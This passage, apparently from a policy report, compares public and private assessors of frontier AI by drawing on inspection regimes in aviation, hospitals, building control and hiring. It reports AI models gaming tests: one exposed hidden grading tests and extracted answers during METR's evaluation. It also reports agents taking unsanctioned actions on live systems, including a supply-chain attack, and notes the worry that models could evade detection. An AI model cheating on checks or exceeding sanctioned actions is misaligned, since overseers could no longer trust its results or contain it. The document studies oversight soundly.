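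The managers' deference to Boeing supports the charge of regulatory capture, the drift of an agency towards serving the industry it oversees. Deception also played a part. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Even a completely impartial agency could have made the same mistake with the same information.

A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and forbids the manufacturer's managers to interfere with that employee's work. Manufacturers also have to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to examine certain new features itself before it can delegate work on them. The agency had already taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019.

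In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. FAA head Mike Whitaker told the Senate that his agency's oversight had been too hands-off. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with the agency.

An AI agency could end up in a similar position if it let developers run the tests and only judged the results. It would then need to protect the developers' testers from their managers and repeat enough tests to notice missing evidence.

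### Cars and driving licences

California's private garages test vehicle emissions for the state. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that drivers could generally give garages and their inspectors an incentive to help cars pass. His working paper *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market* found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. An independent garage that failed one more car a month lost, in the long run, an average of 5.6 inspections a month, so it also lost business from other drivers. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, concluded that the incentive was strong because drivers believed garages differed greatly.

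A state inspector would not lose customers by failing their cars, and neither would a contractor that only ran tests and had no competitors nearby. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency assumed that programs in which garages both tested and repaired cars were only half as effective as those with test-only stations. In 1995 Congress stopped the agency from applying that assumption automatically. The dispute was about whether the same garage should test and repair cars, not whether the tester worked for the government.

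Public employees can also pass people who should fail. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2007) offered some applicants for a driving licence in Delhi a bonus if they got one quickly. These applicants were more likely to get a licence and to pay a private agent who could bypass the official process, and more of them got a licence without knowing how to drive. The government's testers did not depend on repeat customers, but applicants could still pay for leniency through agents.

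### Hospitals that choose their inspector

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, must meet federal safety standards. A hospital can pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect it, or have a state agency do so. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed, using data on more than 4.2 million patients.

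For 15 medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-reviewed hospitals. The difference did not meet the researchers' test for statistical significance. After six kinds of surgery, both groups had a death rate of 2.4%. Accredited hospitals readmitted a slightly smaller share of medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated state-reviewed hospitals somewhat higher.

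These results show no large advantage for either type of inspector, but they are weak evidence of which is stricter. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation (Advisory Board, 2018). Those hospitals' better resources could hide the effect of weaker inspections. In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) objects that the researchers should have measured outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. A hospital might fix a faulty fire door after an inspection without any change in its death rate.

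Comparing the two kinds of inspector at the same hospitals is a more direct test. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2004 on 500 accredited hospitals that state agencies had inspected again for Medicare. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of them. The Joint Commission had not identified such deficiencies in 123 of those, or 78%. Conditions can change between visits, and the state inspectors may have made some mistakes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that they applied the rules more strictly.

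### Building control after Grenfell

In England, developers of most buildings can choose between the local council's inspectors and a private firm. The inspectors who had approved the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower in London, where a fire killed 72 people in 2017, worked for Kensington and Chelsea council, which also owned the building. The public inquiry into the fire found that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, and that competition had given council inspectors a similar conflict.

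At the inquiry's suggestion, the government asked an independent panel whether people with commercial interests should do this work. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026) found problems on both sides. Private firms have no power to enforce the rules, so they must hand a project back to the council when formal action is needed. Some may delay the handover to protect their relationship with the client. Councils can enforce the rules but rarely do. They also compete for work and inspect their own building projects, and some spend the inspection fees on other services.

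The panel called letting builders choose their regulator "incompatible with impartial decision-making". It wants a smaller number of public bodies to assign the work and issue the completion certificates. Private firms and councils could still inspect buildings, and builders could express a preference for a transitional period. The panel also saw a possible conflict within the national Building Safety Regulator, which both decides on high-risk buildings and supervises the whole system.

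The government has not yet adopted this plan, and builders can still choose who inspects most buildings. Dixon (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in May 2026 that the government agreed with the panel's assessment and accepted its general direction. The UK government's initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), promises further analysis and, where necessary, consultation. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the inquiry's two recommendations on the subject as complete, but they only asked for a panel to consider the matter.

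The inquiry wanted the planned construction regulator to certify building products itself. In its 2025 response, the government argued that this would create a new conflict of interest, presumably because the regulator would have to judge its own certificates. The government prefers to license private certifiers and have the regulator oversee them.

Kensington's position is relevant to AI because a government may also want to use the technology it tests. An intelligence agency that finds a model is very good at breaking into computers might see it as both a danger to the public and a useful tool. If the same officials decide whether to use the model and whether it is safe, they have a stake in the safety assessment even though no company pays them.

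### Discretion over whom to inspect

Leaving officials fewer choices can help prevent favouritism, but it can also waste what they know. Duflo and colleagues tested this at 960 factories in Gujarat in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They roughly doubled inspections at half of them and had the pollution control board assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly.

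The board's inspectors had been using local knowledge and earlier readings to find the worst polluters. Random visits often went to plants close to the pollution limit, and the board seldom punished those plants. Using a mathematical model of the board's choices, the researchers estimated that inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

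The benefit is estimated from the model, not measured directly in the experiment. It also doesn't rule out some favouritism, since an inspector could spare a friend and still find most of the worst polluters. But together with the audit experiment in the same state, it suggests that random assignment is more useful for deciding who checks a plant than for deciding which plants to check. An AI agency could let its experts choose which models to examine closely and add a few random checks to discourage favouritism.

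### Federal testing of AI

The main US government body for testing frontier models has already had to change direction after an election. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In its AI plan, the administration told CAISI to check Chinese models for signs of Communist Party propaganda, and that autumn CAISI published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

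That evaluation may have been accurate, and foreign models can pose real risks. But political influence can affect what gets tested even if it does not change the scores. If officials test a foreign model for bias but do not publish comparable results for American models, readers cannot tell whether the American models share its faults.

In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order under which officials and industry executives would plan how the government vets new AI models. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that one option would have put the National Security Agency and other security officials in charge, and that their review would not necessarily have stopped a release. She objects that the companies would help design their own oversight. She also writes that industry sources described CAISI as "sidelined", although it signed new testing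 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the day after the plan became public.

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so, like METR and Apollo, it needs their cooperation to access their models. It does not rely on developers to pay its staff, but its leaders serve an administration that wants American companies to win the AI race. A legal right of access would make a government tester less dependent on developers but would not reduce its exposure to pressure from the White House.

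### Whether the pressures are weaker

In the hospital inspections, state inspectors reported many problems that the accreditor had not reported. This fits the view that an official is under less pressure over a single finding than an auditor who depends on the client. The difference in pressure is much smaller if a public body assigns the auditor and a common fund pays it.

Political pressure is different because it can affect every assessment at once. Suppose three developers each have a dangerous model. In one system, three private auditors each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing the model they test, and their mistakes are independent. In the other, an agency tests all three models, and there is a 5% chance that politicians make it pass them all.

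| Outcome, using invented figures | Three private auditors | One agency |
|---|---|---|
| At least one dangerous model passes | 27% | 5% |
| All three dangerous models pass | 0.1% | 5% |

Using the agency is safer if one bad release is enough to cause a catastrophe, while using private auditors is safer if the main fear is that nobody will report a danger. The auditors' mistakes would not be fully independent, though, because firms competing for the same clients may all become lenient.

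The law can help limit political pressure by requiring an agency to publish its methods before it tests a model, and by requiring any political appointee who overrules the staff to give written reasons. A fixed term for the agency's head would help less than it once would have, since the Supreme Court has recently let the president dismiss the leaders of several agencies despite laws meant to protect them. Publication worked in the contraceptive case, where Hamburg issued a statement saying that the FDA's scientists had found the drug safe and effective for younger girls. The public could then see that the political decision differed from the scientific judgement, and the judge could consider both.

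## Who has the staff, the money and the access

An assessor with no conflicts of interest can still miss a danger if it has too few people, too little computing power or only partial access to the model. The table compares seven assessors in late 2026. For METR and Apollo Research, it gives the size of a recent assessment team instead of total staff, because team size limits what a single assessment can cover. Vals AI is a San Francisco company that ranks models on tasks from law, finance and other fields.

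| Assessor | People | Money | Legal powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | At least 100 | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised in October 2026 | None | Early access, by agreement |
| US federal testing center (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Less than a third of the UK institute's number | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million in 2026 from a loan | None | Early access, by agreement |
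| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, not all of them testers | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand evidence, fine developers and order a recall | A legal right to evaluate models |
| New York's state program | More than 80 contributing scientists | $55 million in founding money, plus shared computing | None of its own | Only what companies make public |
| METR | Two, plus one outsider, on the Hugging Face review | Mostly donations | None | Whatever each developer allows |
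| Apollo Research | Six on its OpenAI assessment | Grants and commercial work | None | Whatever each developer allows |
| Vals AI | A start-up's team | Investors and customers | None | Mainly outside queries |

Only the EU AI Office can force a developer to cooperate. The AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the office, demand documents and test a model through its interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need the office's approval before a release, so the office might not use these powers until a model is on the market. The office's staff also write guidance, coordinate national authorities and promote the use of AI, which leaves fewer of them for testing.

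### Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, which makes it the best-funded public tester of frontier models, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The government's October budget included the extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's workforce at roughly 100, including some people from the intelligence agencies. The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, so the total is probably higher. Its senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that a public body can hire such people if it has enough money and interesting work.

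The UK institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has far less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The UK institute therefore has about eight times the center's regular budget, or almost six times its budget with the loan.

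Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty". That would bring in people with recent experience, though many would presumably return to the industry they had been testing. The center can also draw on expertise elsewhere in the government. Its taskforce on national security risks includes experts from the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

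A bill in the House of Representatives would give the center a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the center would require. A broader draft bill would have the center license and oversee independent verification organizations. The center would then need people who can judge audits as well as test models.

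Besides its money problems, the center has lost two directors. The first lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear the White House could change or suppress its findings.

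The center has also stopped publishing its research, under an order that Transformer dates to June. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. If the center kept testing American models without publishing the results, the public would lose much of the benefit of having a government tester.

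A small budget can also make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests may understate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on each independent attempt. A tester who can afford only one attempt will probably see it fail, but the chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts and more than 99% in 100. A criminal with plenty of computing power could keep trying, so a single attempt would badly understate the danger.

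### What the UK institute found, and what it could not stop

In November 2024 the UK institute and its American counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming skills, and its safeguards. The UK institute found that the model succeeded 36% of the time on apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 29% for the best other model it tested. Testers could routinely get around the safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway, and neither institute had the power to stop it.

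The UK institute can do more today than the American center, but it has no power to block a release. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published about Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that the American center found. The American center may have reported some in confidence. In another test, the UK institute's staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. They pass such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This probably makes models safer, but the company decides whether the fix is good enough.

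A government can block a model without giving its testers much say. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. The department's testing center had apparently examined one of the models days earlier, but Transformer found that the center's work had little influence on the decision. Several officials and business leaders close to the president had more influence.

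Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave national security officials the main role in judging models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director helps set a classified threshold and decides which models cross it. The government then asks developers for voluntary access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to selected partners. The order rules out any licence or permit for releasing a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026).

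### New York's program

In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched what Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls the first state-run AI testing program in the United States. A center at Binghamton University, a public institution, will run it. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them or use them to get dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

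The program probably has more scientists than the federal center has staff, but the numbers are hard to compare because contributing academics may spend most of their time on other work. The program can use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state, universities and private donors. The Binghamton center started with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. None of this money depends on an AI developer's approval, but the center will need new funds when it runs out.

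New York's researchers can study only what companies make public, so they cannot test an unreleased model. Starting in January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The researchers will then have more to read, but the law will not give them access inside the companies.

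They can still do useful work on open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and whose internals outsiders can examine without asking permission. Stein and colleagues recommend that evaluators develop tests on open models and later transfer them to closed ones. New York could supply such tests for a body with better access to run before a release.

### What each kind of access reveals

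*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between questioning a model from outside, inspecting its internal workings and reading the company's records about it. An assessor who can only question a model might see it refuse every request for help with hacking and still not know whether it is safe.

An assessor who can only query a model from outside (black-box access) can reword harmful requests and see whether any gets a harmful answer. If none does, the model may lack the skill, it may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may be removing its harmful answers. Casper and colleagues point out that outside queries do not let an assessor study such a filter separately from the model. There are also too many possible questions to try them all.

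White-box access lets an assessor tell some of these explanations apart. The assessor can bypass the filter and search for wording that defeats the refusal, using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The assessor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a hidden skill appears. If a little training makes a model that always refused hacking tasks good at them, the model probably had the skill already. This matters if thieves could steal the model or if the developer plans to let customers fine-tune it.

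Assessors can use company records, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, to answer different questions. They can check the training data for the test questions, use the developer's own results to decide where to look, and learn from deployment plans who will be able to use the model and with what safeguards. But records cannot show how the model would respond to a new attack, so an assessor who has only records must rely on tests that someone else chose and ran.

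Three of the contributors worked at Apollo Research, which benefits when developers give evaluators more access. Their main technical point doesn't depend on trusting them, though, because an assessor can't run a gradient-based test without access to the model's gradients. It is less clear how often these tests would change a regulator's decision.

A developer can let assessors inspect a model's internals on the developer's machines while preventing them from copying the weights, the numbers the model learns in training. This would work as well for private auditors as for officials, so the risk of theft is a reason to control how assessors work, but only a weak reason to exclude private ones.

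### How many people would be enough

Stein and colleagues based their estimate that a large jurisdiction needs hundreds of public employees on a comparison with other industries. They reason that a public body's capacity should grow with an industry's risk, size and concentration, and point to nuclear safety and the life sciences as fields where oversight takes that many staff. They call the estimate simplistic and warn that the size of the AI industry may be a poor guide to the number of audits. For example, a developer's revenue could double without it releasing more models.

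Counting the work gives a rough check on the estimate. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. Suppose an agency does five assessments of that size for each major developer, covering biology, chemistry, hacking, loss of control and model security. That comes to ten person-years per developer, or 60 for six developers. If each developer releases two major models a year, the total is 120 person-years annually. If the agency needs half as many people again to build tools, manage the work and handle legal disputes, it needs a staff of 180.

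These assumptions are invented, and the result changes in proportion to them. With three developers, the agency would need 90 people, about the size of the UK institute. With six developers and three major models a year from each, it would need 270. The federal center, with perhaps 30 people, could assess only a few models at this depth, even if Congress gave it full legal access.

AI agents add to the work of testing. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the agent had booked the right flight. To find out whether it made a serious mistake in the process, they have to follow every step it took. AI tools can do some of this work, but people still have to check the tools, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found.

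### Tests that reached live systems

In 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on live systems during tests run by private contractors and by a public institute. On 1 October, the AI Security Institute described changes to the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. Three weeks later, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

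A few incidents cannot show whether public or private testers are more careful, especially as nobody has published how many tests each kind ran. They do show that assessors must be able to contain the models they test. A test with real tools and an internet connection can reveal behaviour that a closed simulation would miss, but a mistake in setting it up can hurt people who never agreed to take part. A regulator that licenses private evaluators should inspect their containment before it lets them test dangerous abilities. Agency laboratories need the same inspection, preferably by someone outside the agency.

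Britain plans to spend £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Such a unit could look into accidents at developers, contractors and the institute. When it investigated the institute, one part of the government would be investigating another, so the unit would need the freedom to publish its findings.

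### When an agency hires the evaluator

An agency that cannot recruit enough testers can pay a private firm to do some of the work. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission invited bids to provide the AI Office with about €9 million of technical help on risks including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The developer neither chooses nor pays an evaluator hired this way, which removes the most direct conflict of interest.

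An evaluator paid by the regulator can still have conflicts of interest through its other clients. Suppose a firm earns €1 million a year from the AI Office and €4 million from developers. The office pays the same fee whatever the firm finds, but a harsh report could upset the clients that provide 80% of its income. Officials would therefore have to ask about a contractor's ties to all AI companies, not just the one under assessment.

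The AI Act requires the experts who carry out these evaluations to be independent of all AI providers. A strict reading could exclude some of the few experienced teams, while a looser one would allow evaluators with close ties to companies. The office could reduce the problem by hiring firms with such ties only to build tests, and having its own staff run them and judge the results. It would still need to check that a firm had not left out a test its other clients were likely to fail.

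Some American contractors have fewer financial ties to AI developers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards the government uses to assess frontier models. These centers do not depend on developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

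These centers depend on the government instead. A laboratory that gets most of its income from the Department of Defense may hesitate to report that the NSA, which belongs to the same department, has set a threshold badly. This matters more when the laboratory assesses the government's own methods than when it assesses a company's model, and Liu wants it to help correct errors like a badly set threshold. Publishing an unclassified version of its advice would make it harder for officials to ignore or punish an unwelcome finding.

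Public bodies can also become dependent on developers without hiring anyone. Britain's new biosecurity initiative will receive £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The initiative is separate from the AI Security Institute and may never have to assess either company's models, but if it did, the two companies would have promised it more support than the government had.

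An agency that relies on contractors also needs enough expertise to notice poor work. If a contractor finds no dangerous ability in a model, officials have to know whether it searched hard enough, how much computing it used and what it could not see. A few experienced testers on the agency's own staff could find out by repeating some of the contractor's tests. Without them, the agency would have little basis for deciding when to replace a contractor.

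## What can be certified while safety standards are unsettled?

An independent auditor with full access to a model may still be unable to certify it. Certification takes three things:

- a criterion, which states what must be true of the product;
- a valid measurement, meaning a test whose result reflects the criterion and holds outside the test;
- a threshold, the result that separates a pass from a fail.

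Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two auditors might disagree about what counts as help: one might include any correct answer to a laboratory question, and the other only advice that an amateur could not find in a textbook. They might agree on that but test the model with multiple-choice questions, which may reveal little about what an amateur could do in a laboratory. Or they might have a good test but no threshold, because nobody has decided how much help is too much.

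### One model with three scores

METR (2026) had trouble measuring the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested the model in June. METR used a set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

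The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the estimates robust.

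If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's usual rule, but it would if METR discarded the cheating or counted it as success. More careful testing would not settle which rule is right, because that depends on what the regulator wants to know. Cheating should count as failure if the regulator wants to know how well the model does its assigned work. There is a case for counting it as success if the regulator wants to know what an uncontrolled model could achieve, since breaking into a test system also takes skill. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories using the same scoring rule might still get different results.

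METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable expert opinion, but another expert could weigh the same evidence differently, and no agreed rule exists for deciding between them. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

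A threshold for misconduct would be even harder to set. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. A safe model and a deceptive one could therefore both meet a threshold based on observed misconduct.

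Even an undisputed score may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, says each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several interacting agents, adds more sources of variation.

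### Frontier models and 510(k) devices

An accredited reviewer assessing a surgical mask has an easier job than one assessing AI risk, because the 510(k) route provides a product to compare the mask with and published tests are usually available.

| Condition | 510(k) device | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison product | A predicate already legally on sale | Earlier models, but no regulator has accepted their risks and the new model may have new abilities |
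| Intended use | Stated in the application, and the same as the predicate's | Almost anything a user asks for |
| Known failure rates | Recalls and injury reports for similar products; about 0.8% of cleared devices had a recall of the most serious kind over a decade | Some incident reports, but no reliable rates for the most severe harms |
| Severity of harm | Mostly limited to patients and users; outside reviewers need an FDA exception to handle permanent implants or life-supporting devices | From a wrong answer to mass casualties, including people who never used the model |
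| Change after release | The physical design usually stays the same, though software may change | Developers update models, and customers can train them further or connect them to new tools |

Assessing a small update to a model comes closest to a 510(k) comparison. If a developer changes only the filter that blocks harmful answers, an assessor can rerun the earlier tests and look for differences. But if the update gives the model a new ability, it raises the kind of new safety question that would disqualify a device from the 510(k) route.

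Some other AI assessments also resemble lower-risk device review:

- checking that customers are using the version of the model that the assessors tested;
- checking that a developer carried out the tests and security measures it promised in its published policy;
- asking a model a fixed list of harmful questions and counting how many it refuses, as under China's standard;
- testing a finished application with a single use, such as a program that looks for fractures in X-rays.

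Private auditors could run tests on which two competent assessors should usually agree and whose results a regulator can check at modest cost. They could do this under much the same supervision as accredited device reviewers. However, the certificates would have to be narrow. An auditor can certify that a particular version of a model refused 97% of 2,000 listed questions on a given date, but not that the model is safe, because users can ask questions that are not on the list.

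Device review offers much less guidance on whether a new model would help with a weapon, resist human control or automate AI research. The assessor has no accepted product to compare the model with and few past failures to learn from, and has to decide what to look for. To test a model's safeguards, the assessor can at least repeat a standard set of attacks, but a pass shows only that the safeguards stopped those attacks.

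### Doubts about FDA-style approval

*An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers whether the FDA's approach could work for frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The two powers reinforce each other. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would, so the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely.

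They argue that this works for drugs and the riskiest devices because regulators know what the product is and who makes it, can observe the tests, and have good ways to measure the risks. Frontier AI may not meet these conditions.

A regulator might struggle to say which product it had approved, because an AI model's risks may change when customers train it further or build software around it. Doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients with the same hip implant, but a report about one version of a model may not apply to another. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product.

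Approval before sale may also come too late. A drug that fails its trials poses little danger if it is never sold, but thieves can steal a trained model before its release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run or for the data centre that hosts it.

Their most serious doubt is whether AI risk can be measured. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, they have established tests for liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common it is. An AI regulator may be able to list a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and may not think of other harms at all. Similarly, the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

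Even a mature regulator has trouble enforcing its demands. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but had fulfilled only 26 of those promises by 2013. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and frontier AI developers face far less scrutiny than banks do. A developer might also conceal a model or train it abroad, although the huge amount of computing needed would make this harder.

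Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. The FDA's powers grew gradually. A 1906 law let the federal government remove dangerous medicines from sale but not block them in advance, and companies did not have to prove that drugs were effective until after 1962. Scientists also found early signs that a drug was working, such as a shrinking tumour, that regulators could measure without waiting to see how long patients lived. AI researchers might eventually find comparable signs of danger. But Carpenter and Ezell accept that learning from experience is a poor way to deal with a catastrophe that society might not recover from.

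These doubts have little bearing on who should assess AI risk. A private auditor would have the same trouble measuring risk as an agency, and might have less power to see a developer's records. Incidents in 2026 have since given regulators more evidence about how AI agents misbehave, but not enough to estimate how often the worst outcomes will occur.

### Does uncertainty favour an agency or a market?

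Because safety standards are unsettled, the Ada Lovelace Institute favors relying on accountable officials. Hadfield and Clark see the same problem as a reason to let private bodies compete to invent better tests.

The case for officials is good where the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk the public should bear. But accountability does not help an agency measure deception in a model. The agency also needs a sensible rule for deciding under uncertainty. Officials would approve no models if they refused every one for which someone could imagine a catastrophe, but they might approve all of them if they required proof of danger before refusing. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine a terrible outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

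The case for competition depends on how the regulator uses the competitors. Suppose five teams work independently, and each has a 20% chance of finding a hidden flaw in a model. If all five test it, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 67%, compared with 20% if the developer hires only one of them. That 20% may be lower if the developer can shop for a lenient assessor. Several teams therefore help most when they test the same model or share their methods. Someone must also be able to tell which method is better, which is difficult if a missed danger may not appear for years.

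Variety could come from countries as well as private firms. Carpenter and Ezell note that countries can learn from each other's experiments, though they may also compete to offer the weakest rules. With medicines, Europe instead moved towards the stricter American system.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires private audits but sets no pass mark. The law, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor to check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

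The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) also notes that the test covers only one kind of bias, based on race and gender.

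Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview would not need an audit. Wright and colleagues found only 13 distinct audit reports. They call the situation "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or exempt.

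Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They had 116, published in 44 reports and carried out by 11 known auditors. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. They also found several problems with the measurements:

- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real applicants. Some auditors had produced the scores with a random number generator, which could not reveal how the tool treated anyone.
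- Auditors could pool data from several employers, so an employer could rely on an audit that included none of its own applicants.
- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Sometimes the applicants with missing information greatly outnumbered the rest.
- In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The law's definition should make this impossible, because it compares each group with the one that has the highest rate.

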